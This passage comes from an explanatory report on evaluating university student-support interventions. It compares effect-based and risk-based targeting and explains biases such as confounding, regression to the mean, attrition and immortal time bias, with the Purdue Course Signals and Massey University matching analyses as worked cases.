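| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, by a simple model of the odds | about 41.7% | about 75% |
| Everyone | about 43.4% | 100% |

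The filing rates for a random half, the simple model and everyone are calculated here from the other results. A risk list would start with the students least likely to file, and choosing them was worse than choosing at random. Reversing the list, so that it started with the students most likely to file, worked well, and for large groups it worked better than the causal forest.

The most successful rule put students with a middling chance of filing first and those with a low chance last. It came from a model like the example above, in which reminders multiply every student's odds by the same amount:

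log odds of filing = α(x) + βt.

Here α(x) comes from the student's predicted chance of filing without reminders, t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 otherwise, and the multiplier is e to the power β. The confidence interval for this rule (67 to 84 per cent of the full gain) overlaps with the one for the causal forest (60 to 77 per cent), so it is less certain that the rule beats the forest than that the risk list fails.

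Athey and colleagues think that a text was unlikely to persuade students who were unlikely to file, and that reminders worked best on students who were already close to filing. An advising meeting might have a different pattern, because an adviser can deal with problems that a text cannot. Choosing whom to help matters more when the help is expensive. Reminders cost very little and did no detectable harm in the experiment, so by the decision rule the university should send them to everyone.

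### When estimates of the effect are noisy

Models that estimate who will respond, which marketers call uplift models, need far more data than models of risk. In a group of 400 similar students, half of whom got a reminder, with filing rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the overall filing rate is about 5 points. The margin of error on the reminder's effect is about 10 points, because the effect is a difference between two groups of 200. An effect of 6 points could easily be missed, and a difference in effects between two such groups of 400 would be even harder to detect.

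Even with 25,000 students, the causal forest exaggerated how much the effects differed between students. When students were ranked by effects estimated from data from before the spring 2017 semester, the top quarter responded slightly less than the next quarter, though the gap was within the margin of error.

Some researchers conclude that predicting outcomes can be a better way to choose people for an intervention than estimating its effect on each of them. Fernández-Loría and Loría observe that an advertising campaign may influence only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, which makes it very hard to estimate how its effect varies. They suggest looking for signs of amenability, meaning how easily the intervention can influence a person. A predictive score ranks people by effect if their characteristics are related to the predicted quantity only through amenability, and if that quantity rises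 steadily with amenability.

Interest in a product may meet these conditions. When under 1 per cent of people buy, even those with the highest scores may have only a 10 per cent chance of buying, so the most interested people are still undecided. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reports that predicted outcomes can work better than estimated effects when effects are small and outcomes carry information about them, because a stable ranking with some bias can lead to fewer wrong choices than an unbiased one that is mostly noise.

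This is a good argument for using predictions, but it does not justify starting with the students at highest risk. In New York, ranking students by the same predictions worked well in one order and badly in the other. Athey and colleagues say both orders were plausible beforehand and they learned which was better only from the experiment, so a university without a trial would have to guess.

Their simple model is a useful compromise because it relies mostly on the easy prediction and uses the trial to estimate a single multiplier. In simulations based on the 2017 data, it did well when effects varied about as much as the team had estimated. The causal forest did best when effects varied three times as much. With half as many students, the forest did comparatively worse when effects varied little.

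The simple model also has a weakness with the students a support team most needs to know about, those at high risk. In simulated trials, *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) found that a logistic regression, the same general type of model, predicted effects less accurately for people at high or low baseline risk than for those in the middle.

Sharma and Wilder found the same shortage of information in their five trials. Choosing people by estimated effect was clearly better than choosing them by risk only for the Tennessee classes. When the researchers used people's actual outcomes to estimate the effects, imitating a much better model, choosing by effect was better in all five trials. Those outcomes aren't known when people are chosen, so the result is an upper limit on what better data might achieve.

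### Choosing between kinds of help

So far we have considered a single intervention, where the only decision is who should get it. Advisers usually have several interventions to choose from. A student who lacks the maths for a course may need tutoring, while one who works too many hours at a job may need money.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, study what a college should measure before it intervenes. In their simplest model, a student succeeds only if two conditions hold, and the college can fix one of them. Suppose students stay enrolled if they have both enough time and enough maths, and leave otherwise. A quarter of 1,600 students lack time, a quarter lack maths, and the two problems are unrelated. Then 900 students have both and will stay, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only maths and 100 lack both. Financial aid fixes the first problem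 and tutoring fixes the second, but no student can get both aid and tutoring.

A perfect prediction identifies the 700 students who will leave, but not what each of them needs. If the college tutors all 700 in maths, it keeps the 300 who lack only maths and wastes its effort on the other 400. The table compares this prediction with two other things the college could find out. Net benefit is measured in units of the value of keeping one student, and each form of help costs 0.3 units per student.

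| What the college knows | What it does | Students helped | Students saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | Tutors all of them | 700 | 300 | 90 |
| Who lacks time | Gives all of them aid | 400 | 300 | 180 |
| Who lacks only maths | Tutors all of them | 300 | 300 | 210 |

Asking students about their working hours predicts departures less accurately than the perfect score, but it doubles the net benefit. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for outcomes that are either good or bad. Knowing the outcome in advance is the best guide to action only if a single action, which they call a sufficient action, produces the good outcome for everyone. Otherwise some other measurement is better. They also show that when a college can take several measurements, the predicted outcome usually does not belong in the best set.

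The proof assumes that the college knows exactly how each problem leads to failure and can measure whatever it likes, which is not true of any real college. The theorem also compares prediction with the best possible measurement, so prediction can be worse than that and still be useful. In the table, perfect prediction still produces a benefit of 90. A college can reasonably use a risk score to decide whom an adviser talks to first, provided that the adviser then uses the conversation, or a short diagnostic test, to decide what help to offer.

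A university that wants to rank several kinds of help on one list must also measure their effects in the same way. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026), a paper on health care, requires the same outcome, follow-up period and comparison treatment for everything on the list. A trial of tutoring that measured exam marks and a trial of grants that measured whether students continued their studies would not meet this requirement.

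### Better predictions or more staff

A university with money to spend on student support could improve its model or hire another adviser. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two by dividing the gain from a small expansion of capacity by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. The predictions here are of each person's benefit, not their risk. If benefits follow a normal distribution and a linear model, the ratio is

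γ / α,

where γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the predictions explain and α is the share of people the programme can help. If the predictions explain 1 per cent of the variation, γ is 0.1. With room for 2 per cent of students, the ratio is 5, so expanding capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than five times as much. With room for half the students, the ratio falls to 0.2 and better prediction has the advantage at equal cost.

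Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider a different goal, finding as many as possible of the people who will do worst. Suppose a university wants to find the worst-off fifth of its students, has enough staff to check on a fifth of all students, and has a model that explains 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Under their formula for normally distributed outcomes, the university would find about 44 per cent of the worst-off fifth. Doubling the number of students it checks would raise this to 69 per cent, while improving the model to explain 45 per cent of the variation would raise it only to 54 per cent.

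"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" describes prediction as a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it adds most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results, although they don't fit the assumptions behind the paper's formula.

Both analyses assume that the help is worthwhile. Perdomo limits the results to interventions that benefit a large share of people, such as vaccinations, and to cases where the planner knows the costs. If calls have no effect, doubling their number won't help. If they harm some students, predictions can also help identify whom not to call.

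Low cost can also be a reason to use prediction. Scoring one more student costs almost nothing, while an extra adviser needs a salary every year. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each was a "free lunch", benefiting society at no net cost to the government. But they take their results as a reason to develop and carefully evaluate more algorithms, not as proof that governments should expand the existing ones.

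### Serving the worst-off first

Some people would help the students at highest risk first, even if others would benefit more. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this, and that it fits common ideas about who deserves help. They ask institutions to defend the choice on those grounds rather than present it as efficient.

The decision rule can include such a preference. If w(x) is the extra weight the university gives to a student's success, it should help when

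w(x) × τ(x) × v > c.

In the example with the odds, a student with a 5 per cent chance of success gains 1.6 points and one with a 50 per cent chance gains 7.4. To help the first student before the second, the university would have to value the first student's success about 4.6 times as highly. Sharma and Wilder ran similar calculations on their trials and found that, where choosing by effect had any advantage, choosing by risk usually became better only if a policymaker gave people at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of those at the 25th.

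Those weights apply to results, so they can't justify help that has no effect. Someone might reply that struggling students are entitled to an offer of support whether or not it changes their grades. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such views.

A high risk score is also an imperfect guide to who is worst off, because a student can score high without being disadvantaged. A university that wants to put disadvantaged students first needs to define disadvantage and measure it.

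Athey and colleagues also suggest using estimates of the effect to find the students whom the current help does not benefit and design something better for them. In New York, that would mean finding out why the students least likely to renew their aid ignored the reminders.

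## Why activity logs cannot by themselves show that an intervention works

The City University of New York could measure what its reminders did because it had assigned them at random. Most universities have only their ordinary records of which students the system flagged, whom staff reached and how those students fared. The obvious analysis compares students who got help with students who did not, but the result has two parts:

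observed difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | helped] + (E[Y(0) | helped] − E[Y(0) | not helped]).

The difference in average outcomes between students who got help and students who didn't is the sum of two parts. One is the average effect of the help on the students who got it. The other is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups if no one had received help. The records contain only the sum, so they are not enough on their own to separate the effect from the bias.

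Researchers use causal diagrams to work out where such gaps come from. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, builds these diagrams from three shapes. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In a fork, one variable affects two others. In a collider, two variables both affect a third.

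### Motivated students seek help

Motivation makes students more likely both to ask for help and to pass. Students who ask for help will therefore pass more often even if the help is useless. Motivation is a confounder, a variable that influences both who gets the intervention and how they fare.

Students who ask for support can be unusual, as Nottingham Trent's trial shows. The university emailed 1,162 flagged students inviting them to request a support call, and TASO reports that only 50 booked one. Of those 50, 62 per cent answered the call, compared with 41 per cent of the students whom staff phoned without waiting for a request. If the university had offered only optional calls, a comparison based on its records would have been between the 4 per cent of students most willing to act on an email and everyone else. Earlier grades might account for part of the difference between those groups,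 but no LMS records motivation directly.

### Students who answer the phone

The same problem remains when staff call everyone, because students still decide whether to answer. Suppose staff phone 1,000 flagged students, 400 answer, and the conversations have no effect. Of the students who answer, 60 per cent would pass anyway, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The records will show 240 passes among the 400 and 180 among the other 600, so the calls will seem to raise the pass rate by 30 percentage points. In the diagram, a student's circumstances affect both answering and passing, and no arrow connects the conversation to the result.

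Now suppose that 30 per cent of each group would have passed without a conversation, and that a conversation adds 30 percentage points. The records would again contain 240 passes among the 400 and 180 among the 600. Because an effect of zero and an effect of 30 points produce identical records, no analysis of those records alone can tell them apart. Statisticians say such an effect is not identified.

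An intention-to-treat analysis would distinguish the two cases by comparing all 1,000 students, whether or not they answered, with a similar group that nobody phoned. The pass rate among the 1,000 is 42 per cent in both cases. In the group that nobody phoned, it would be 42 per cent if the calls do nothing and 30 per cent if they work.

The programme at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane had no such group. *Good practice for enhancing the engagement and success of commencing students* (Nelson, Quinn and colleagues, 2012) describes how trained later-year students phoned every first-year student flagged as at risk, for example for failing or not submitting an assignment. In 2008 and 2009, the programme flagged 1,848 of 10,706 students, and the callers reached 945 of those flagged. Students they could not reach got an email with study tips.

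Of the students reached, 89.2 per cent completed the final assessment, compared with 66.6 per cent of those not reached. Their average grade was also higher, at 4.0 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale. Nelson and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the two groups in gender, international status, rural background or English-language background. They did not check earlier grades, working hours or, most importantly, whether a student had already given up.

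To see how much that last omission could matter, suppose about 229 of the 903 unreached students, a quarter of them, had stopped studying before they were called, and so neither answered nor sat the final assessment. If the others completed it at the same rate as the students who were reached, the unreached group's overall rate would be 66.6 per cent, and the whole gap would exist even if the calls had no effect.

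Nelson and colleagues also followed students for a year in only three of the pilot's five units, the three where the first results had been favourable. They found that 76.9 per cent of the students reached by the calls were still enrolled, compared with 45.8 per cent of those not reached. They say they cannot categorically conclude that the calls caused the difference, but they find the evidence "somewhat compelling".

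This bias may not always run in the same direction. The same programme phoned 4,680 people who had been slow to accept a place or had not enrolled correctly. About a third enrolled, whether or not the callers had reached them. The calls may have had no effect on two similar groups, or selection bias may have cancelled out a real effect. A university therefore cannot correct the results of one calling campaign by subtracting the bias found in another.

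### Staff who choose whom to contact

Advisers often know things that are not in the database. A tutor may have heard about a student's bereavement or new job. Hearing about it affects whether the tutor calls, and the event itself affects whether the student passes, so the diagram is again a fork.

Suppose 200 students have the same risk score, but half are in a family crisis. Of those in crisis, 30 per cent will pass, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Staff know who is in crisis, and they call 80 of those students and 20 of the others. The calls have no effect. Of the 100 students they call, 38 pass, compared with 62 of the 100 they don't call. The calls appear to lower the pass rate by 24 percentage points, even though every student had the same risk score.

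The bias is in the opposite direction if staff choose students who seem likely to respond. Staff at Massey University choose whom to contact, so either bias is possible there. At Nottingham Trent, tutors could stop calls to students on a study break, so a comparison of called and uncalled students would show unusually low activity in the uncalled group for a reason unrelated to the calls.

### Recovery after a bad fortnight

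A student's activity in any fortnight depends partly on lasting habits and partly on temporary events such as a cold or a broken laptop. Habits also affect activity in the next fortnight, while the cold affects only this one. When students are flagged, their habits and recent events are both likely to be unfavourable. By the next fortnight most of the temporary problems have passed, so the flagged students' average activity rises even without help, an effect called regression to the mean.

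If average activity μ and its spread stay the same, and the correlation between one fortnight and the next is ρ, the expected activity of students who started at x is roughly

μ + ρ(x − μ).

Suppose students are active on an average of 10 days per fortnight, the correlation ρ between one fortnight's activity and the next is 0.6, and the flagged students were active on one day. Their expected activity in the next fortnight is 10 + 0.6 × (1 − 10), or 4.6 days. A before-and-after chart would show their activity more than quadrupling even if the email they were sent had no effect.

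Flagged students at Nottingham Trent start with no recorded activity, so their activity can hardly fall further. The university rates engagement from 1 to 5. Between the ten days after the flag and the first four weeks of the next term, the average rose from 1.77 to 2.24 in the group due an automatic call, and from 1.78 to 2.28 in the group that got an email inviting them to request a call. The calls would have seemed to work if the university had looked only at the first group.

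It is unclear how much of the rise was regression to the mean, because both groups got an email, a new term had begun, and the university also phoned students in the email group who triggered a second alert.

### Students who disappear from the data

Some of that rise also came from students leaving. TASO explains that engagement ratings are missing for students who withdrew before the end of data collection. In the call group, 1,032 of 1,045 students had a rating just after the flag, but only 947 had one the next term. Giving all the missing students the lowest rating, 1, would lower the later average from 2.24 to about 2.12.

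This kind of loss becomes more serious when the intervention affects who leaves. Remaining in the data is then a collider, a variable affected by both the intervention and the student's difficulties. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged students would pass and 40 would fail. A call persuades 20 of the 40 to withdraw and changes nothing else. The pass rate among students who finish the course rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although 60 students pass either way. Curtin's scheme for first-year students led more medium-risk students to withdraw early, so it could have looked successful if its evaluators had counted only students who stayed.

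Testimonials have the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues phoned 85 students to ask how they felt about the calls in Brisbane, and reached 56, most of whom were positive. All 56 had answered the original call, were still enrolled a year later, and answered the phone again, so they could not include a student who had found the first call discouraging and left.

Statistical corrections for missing students depend on assumptions about why those students went missing. Da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, modelled weekly withdrawals in 32,593 enrolments at Britain's Open University. They ended follow-up for students with no recorded withdrawal at the last week of LMS activity. The usual correction assumes that the end of follow-up is unrelated to the risk of withdrawing, after adjusting for the recorded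 data. But a student who stops using the LMS may be about to withdraw, and da Silva and colleagues accept that their data probably violate this assumption.

### Staying long enough to count as helped

Students who stay enrolled longer have more chances to use an alert tool, so use can be associated with retention even if the tool has no effect and neither students nor staff choose who uses it. Suppose 20 per cent of a group of 1,000 students leave after the first term. Each term, half of the enrolled students are assigned at random to a course that uses the tool. If an analyst then sorts the students by how many of these courses they took over the year, every student with two or more will have stayed past the first term, because those who left could have taken at most one.

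| Courses with the tool | Left after term one | Continued | Continuation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Two | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Students with two such courses have a continuation rate of 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent (600 of 800) for everyone else. The benefit seems to grow with the number of courses. But a student must continue into the second term to take a second course, so nobody with two courses could have left after the first term. The analyst has mistaken a result of continuing for a cause of it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because members of the treated group cannot "die" during the time it takes to join it.

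A fair comparison groups students by whether they had taken a course with the tool by the end of the first term. Of the 500 who had, 400 continued, and so did 400 of the 500 who had not.

### Purdue's claims for Course Signals

Purdue University's claims about Course Signals, its traffic-light warning system, became the best-known case of this error in higher education. In a July 2012 article in EDUCAUSE Review, Purdue's Matthew Pistilli and two colleagues grouped one intake of students by how many Signals courses they took while at the university.

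| Signals courses taken | Students | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

The article concluded that Course Signals improved retention, by nearly 20 percentage points for students who had taken at least one Signals course. *Student retention software comes under microscope* (Straumsheim, 2013) reports that a university press release in September 2013 said taking two Signals courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48 per cent. Pistilli called two courses "the magic number" and suggested that students changed their habits after hearing the same advice from two instructors.

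Michael Caulfield, who directed blended and networked learning at Washington State University's Vancouver campus, had already suggested a simpler explanation in *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012), which is that students who stay will take more Signals courses just because they take more courses. *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (Hapgood, 2013), a post on Caulfield's blog, illustrated this with a calculation. If a quarter of courses use Signals, a student who takes four courses and then leaves has a 26 per cent chance of having taken two or more Signals courses. For a student who stays and takes ten, the chance is about 75 per cent.

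Caulfield (2013), in *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue*, compared the problem to car accidents. People who have had many accidents tend to have lived longer, because each year of life brings another chance of having one. Purdue could easily have checked for the problem, for instance by leaving out students who dropped out in the first semester and comparing only those with a full course load.

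Caulfield also noticed that the benefit of taking a single Signals course had disappeared. In the 2007 intake, 97 per cent of students with one such course stayed for a second year, compared with 83 per cent of those with none. In the 2009 intake, the two rates were the same. He thought this was because more courses had adopted Signals, so even students who soon left had usually taken one.

The simple model doesn't quite produce that result. If every course is equally likely to use Signals, and students who leave take four courses while those who stay take ten, the odds of staying are 2.5 times (10/4) as high for students with one Signals course as for those with none. This ratio stays the same however many courses use Signals, so something else must have changed. Purdue's own article notes that Signals ran mainly in large introductory courses that well-prepared students often skip. One possibility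 is that, as Signals spread, these students made up a larger share of the group with no Signals courses, and they were likely to stay anyway.

In October 2013 Alfred Essa, head of research and analytics at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, built a simulation that replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate" and assumed that chocolate had no effect on whether students stayed. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that simulated students who received more chocolates still had higher retention rates, because those who stayed longer had more chances to get one. The simulation showed that Purdue's pattern could arise without any benefit from the software. Determining how much of the pattern arose this way would require Purdue's individual student records.

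Pistilli told Straumsheim that the work was "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and that more research was needed. He was willing to discuss access to the data but warned that releasing it could violate students' privacy. In *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013), Caulfield concluded from Purdue's replies that the university had not controlled for the problem. He expected a corrected estimate to be positive but well below 21 per cent, though nobody had published one. Two years later a Purdue spokesman still cited "raw data" on graduation rates 20 per cent higher, and e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition* called on the university to retract the claim and apologise.

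The critics did not challenge Purdue's results within courses. After Purdue introduced Signals, the share of students with an A or B rose from 30 to 57 per cent in a statistics course and from 56 to 65 per cent in a psychology course. e-Literate's retrospective, *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, says that these results still stand and that the long-term effect is neither proved nor disproved.

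The better grades in courses that used Signals do not establish that Signals caused them, although immortal time does not affect these results. The results compare each course with an earlier semester under the same professor. The students were different, and the statistics class had shrunk from 486 to 297. A professor who adopts a new warning system may also change the teaching or the tests.

### What clicks measure

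Universities often use LMS activity both to flag students and to judge whether an intervention worked. Studying affects how much students click, but so do the design of the course and the intervention itself. An email that asks a student to log in may produce a login but no studying. Recorded activity then rises, while the student's chance of passing stays the same.

Nottingham Trent's engagement rating reduces each of the dashboard's daily records to a yes or a no, so a brief login counts the same as an evening of work in the LMS. Attendance records are also incomplete, because departments decide which sessions go through the central timetable and lecturers decide whether to take a register.

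Activity logs are also hard to compare across courses. As e-Literate points out, a lack of forum posts means nothing if the instructor does not use the forum. Purdue therefore compared each student's activity with the class average. This helps account for differences between courses, but not for students who read the textbook offline.

Poor measurement also weakens attempts to remove confounding. An analyst may compare only students with the same number of clicks, hoping they are equally motivated. If clicks measure motivation badly, much of the difference in motivation will remain, even though the groups look matched.

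### Flagged students with nobody to compare them with

To estimate an effect among students with characteristics x, an analyst needs some who got the intervention and some who did not:

0 < P(intervention | x) < 1.

A university that calls every flagged student breaks this condition. In the diagram, the flag alone then determines whether staff try to call, so they try to call either all or none of the students with the same characteristics. Brisbane's programme tried to phone all its flagged students, and automatic calls were Nottingham Trent's normal practice before the trial.

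An analyst can still fit a model to the unflagged students and extend it to the flagged ones, but the estimated effect of the intervention then depends on the shape of the model. For example, staff might phone every student with fewer than 15 clicks and nobody else. Among the students they don't phone, suppose the pass rate falls in a straight line from 90 per cent at 45 clicks to 75 per cent at 15. Extending that line gives a pass rate of 70 per cent at 5 clicks. But if many students with 5 clicks have already given up, only 50 per cent might pass without a call. Calls that had no effect would then appear to lower their pass rate by 20 percentage points.

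The Open University data that da Silva and colleagues used contain no record of interventions, so they cannot be used to compare students who received one with students who did not. Their software instead simulates a policy that flags a student after a week without LMS activity. In one scenario, it reduces the student's estimated risk of withdrawal by a chosen percentage for two weeks. If h is the weekly risk, the share of students remaining is the product of (1 − h) over the weeks. With a weekly risk of 5 per cent, 90.3 per cent remain after two weeks. Reducing the risk by a fifth, to 4 per cent, raises this to 92.2 per cent.

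The projected gain of 1.9 points comes entirely from the assumption that support reduces risk by a fifth, so it is not evidence for the policy. Da Silva and colleagues describe a positive result in such a scenario as true by definition. A university could still use the software to see how many students a rule would flag and when, or how large an effect would have to be to matter.

### Help that spreads between classmates

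Writing a student's potential outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that the student's result depends only on their own treatment. Suppose an adviser calls one student and explains how to get an extension, and the student tells a friend. The diagram then needs an arrow from the first student's call to the friend's result. If calls raise the pass rate from 40 to 60 per cent, and shared advice raises it to 50 per cent among uncalled classmates, comparing called and uncalled students will show a gain of 10 points instead of 20.

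Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If the students who are called fill all the tutoring appointments, their uncalled classmates may do worse than they would have without the scheme, and the gap between the groups will include that harm. TASO considered spillover unlikely in the Nottingham Trent trial because the calls and emails went directly to individuals. That is reasonable for a private phone call, but the trial did not measure spillover.

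Caulfield's article in EDUCAUSE Review suggests that students may raise their grades in a Signals course by taking time away from other subjects. An evaluation of the Signals course alone would measure the improvement but not any decline in those other subjects.

### What feature importance can and cannot tell staff

Many risk models come with a ranking of feature importance, which measures how much the predictions depend on each input. LMS logins can rank at the top because they help predict the outcome, for any of the reasons above, even if logging in more would not help students. For example, motivated students may both log in often and pass, in which case a campaign to increase logins would do so without improving pass rates.

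A real cause can also come last in a model's importance ranking. Suppose that attending classes raises a student's mid-term mark and affects the final result only through that mark. Once the model has the mark, attendance adds no information, so its importance may be zero, even though getting more students to attend would help them pass.

*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* similarly argues that failing a key course predicts dropout well among engineering students in Argentina, but that the failure and the dropout may share an earlier cause. From the records of 16,868 students, it estimates that passing at most one subject by the end of the second term raises the probability of dropping out within three years by 25.3 percentage points, compared with 12.7 points for repeating the key algebra course for the first time.

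These estimates are closer to what a university needs than an importance ranking is, but they rely on the records containing everything that affects both progress and dropout. A full-time job, for example, might cause a student to pass few subjects and later drop out. Even if slow progress causes dropout, a university cannot directly make students pass more subjects. It has to choose an intervention such as tutoring, a lighter timetable or easier exams, and each could have a different effect.

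### Why more data does not remove the bias

In the phone example, the estimated gain of 30 points has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 100,000 flagged students instead of 1,000, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be 30 and the true effect would still be zero. Adding students reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error caused by systematic differences between students who answer and those who don't.

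Adjusting for more variables can help if they measure the right things, but it can also make the estimate worse. *Causal Inference and Bias in Learning Analytics* (Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler, 2022) describes three common errors. Confounding occurs when an analyst leaves out a common cause of the intervention and the outcome. Overcontrol occurs when an analyst adjusts for a step through which the intervention works. If calls help by sending students to tutoring, then comparing only students with the same number of tutoring visits hides the benefit. Collider bias occurs when an analyst adjusts for something that two variables both affect, such as by including only students who are still enrolled.

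We cannot tell from the data alone whether tutoring visits are a confounder or a result of the call. The dates help, but someone who knows how the support works has to specify what causes what. Matched comparisons and natural experiments can remove some of these biases, but each method relies on its own assumptions. Susnjak and colleagues, who use matching, warn that groups that look well balanced may still differ in motivation or in pressures outside university.

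Whether an intervention appears to work can depend on the statistical method. In *From prediction to impact*, Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues (2017) evaluated a 2012 to 2014 retention programme with 11,160 students, 1,868 of whom a model had flagged. They found a small positive association between the support and retention using common statistical methods, but no effect using mixed-effects models, which allow the baseline to differ between individuals or groups. The mixed-effects models accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the data, but even a model that fits the outcomes almost perfectly can give a wrong estimate of what would have happened without the support.

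## Matched comparisons and natural experiments

A researcher who cannot assign help at random needs another way to estimate what would have happened without it. They can compare students who got help with students who did not but whose records look the same. They can also look for a natural experiment, a rule or event that gave help to some students but not to others who were otherwise very similar.

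### Matching on the chance of getting help

Suppose staff contact 60 of the 100 students who failed a course last year and 80 of the 400 who did not, and the contact has no effect. Half of the students who failed last year will pass this year, as will 80 per cent of the others. Of the 140 students contacted, 94 pass (67 per cent), compared with 276 of the other 360 (77 per cent), so the contact seems to do harm. Comparing students with the same record correctly shows no effect, because contacted and uncontacted students within each group pass at the same rate.

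Real records contain dozens of characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no items already allow more than a million combinations, so most students have no exact double. Researchers therefore often match on the propensity score,

e(x) = P(T = 1 | x),

where T is 1 for students who get the help. A risk score predicts who will do badly, whereas a propensity score predicts whom staff will help. Among students with the same propensity score, those who got help and those who did not have, on average, the same mix of the characteristics in x.

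This removes the bias only if nothing outside x affects both which students get help and how they would have fared. Researchers cannot confirm that assumption from the records, because it concerns factors that were not recorded.

### How Massey University's evaluators chose a comparison group

Susnjak and colleagues used matching to evaluate support for 1,859 students at Massey University whom staff had emailed, phoned or texted between 2022 and 2024. The possible comparison students were on the same programmes in the same years and had no recorded contact. The team chose among them as follows:

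1. They took each student's grades, failures, withdrawals and progress as of 31 December before the year of contact, along with details such as age, study load and hours of outside commitments. They added the university's own risk score from the month before the contact.
2. They fitted a model of who received support, which gave each student a propensity score.
3. They compared students only within the same programme and study mode (distance or on campus), and only if their propensity scores were close.
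4. From the remaining candidates they picked up to two for each supported student. The gap in risk scores counted for three-quarters of the measure of similarity, and all other characteristics together for one quarter.

The matching puts so much weight on the recent risk score because some students stop studying without telling anyone. Suppose staff phone a student in May, and another student with the same December grades gave up in March but is still officially enrolled. Comparing the two would make the call look effective, since the student who got it was still studying in May. Massey's score draws on daily LMS activity and drops when a student stops logging in, so matching on it should exclude most of those who have already left.

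It will not exclude all of them because, as Susnjak and colleagues accept, a student may have given up and still log in occasionally. They also do not say which month's score they used for students nobody contacted, and a score from too early in the year would miss students who left later.

The matched groups' averages differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation on every recorded characteristic, and by less than a tenth on most, including the risk score. Some students, including many first-years, had too little academic history to match, so the results mainly describe continuing students.

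### Doubly robust estimation

After matching, the team used a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models. One predicts a student's outcome with help, m₁(x), and without it, m₀(x). The other is the propensity score. In its standard form, the estimated effect is the average over all students of

m₁(x) − m₀(x) + T(Y − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x)).

The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the prediction errors. If a student had a 25 per cent chance of getting help and got it, their error counts four times, to represent them and three similar students who did not get help. In large samples, the estimate is sound if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. If the outcome predictions are right, the errors average out to zero and the correction makes no difference. If they are wrong but the propensity scores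 are right, the correction removes the bias.

This protects against a badly specified model, but not against a missing variable. Both models use the same x, so a confounder missing from the records can bias both.

| Outcome at Massey | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Courses failed in the year of contact | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| Courses passed in that year | +0.61 | −0.45 to 1.60 |
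| Share of courses passed in that year | +12.8 points | −1.6 to 26.6 |
| Average grade over the whole degree so far | +8.8 points | 2.7 to 14.0 |
| Courses failed over the whole degree so far | −3.60 | −5.31 to −1.92 |
| Share of the qualification completed | +7.9 points | −1.4 to 17.6 |

Susnjak and colleagues conclude that support reduced failures and raised grades, but that its effect on progress towards the degree is uncertain. However, their two results for failed courses are inconsistent. By the end of the year of contact, supported students had failed 3.60 fewer courses in total than the comparison group, but only 0.78 fewer during that year. The remaining difference of about 2.8 must have arisen earlier, when almost none of the supported students had received any support (only 78 of the 1,859 had support in more than one year). The estimates come from separate models, so they need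 not add up exactly, but their confidence intervals do not overlap.

The grade result has a similar problem. If a student took half of their courses in the year of contact, their grades that year would have to be almost 18 points higher to raise their overall average by 8.8 points.

The most likely explanation is that the supported students already had better records than the students they were compared with in the final calculation. The matching had made the groups look similar, but the later weighting may have brought back some of the difference. The figure of 0.78 is the most credible result because it covers only the year of contact, but it may still be too large, because students who have failed fewer courses in the past tend to fail fewer in the future.

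### What advisers knew and the score did not

The risk score was only one of the main inputs Massey's staff used when deciding whom to contact. Suppose 1,000 students have identical records and risk scores. Half have just solved a problem at home and will fail an average of one course each, while the others will fail an average of three. Staff know which students are in each group and prefer to help those who are ready to study. They contact 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, and the contact has no effect.

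Every student has the same score, but the 400 contacted students fail an average of 1.5 courses and the other 600 fail an average of 2.3. Support seems to prevent 0.8 failures per student, about as many as at Massey. Matching on the score removes only the bias that comes from information in the score.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such hidden information would have to be to explain a result. The Massey team used a version devised by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which starts from matched pairs. If nothing hidden affected the choice, each student in a pair was equally likely to be the one who got support. The analysis then allows for a hidden factor that could multiply one student's odds of support by up to Γ. With Γ = 2.5, that student's chance of being the one supported could be as high as 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent.

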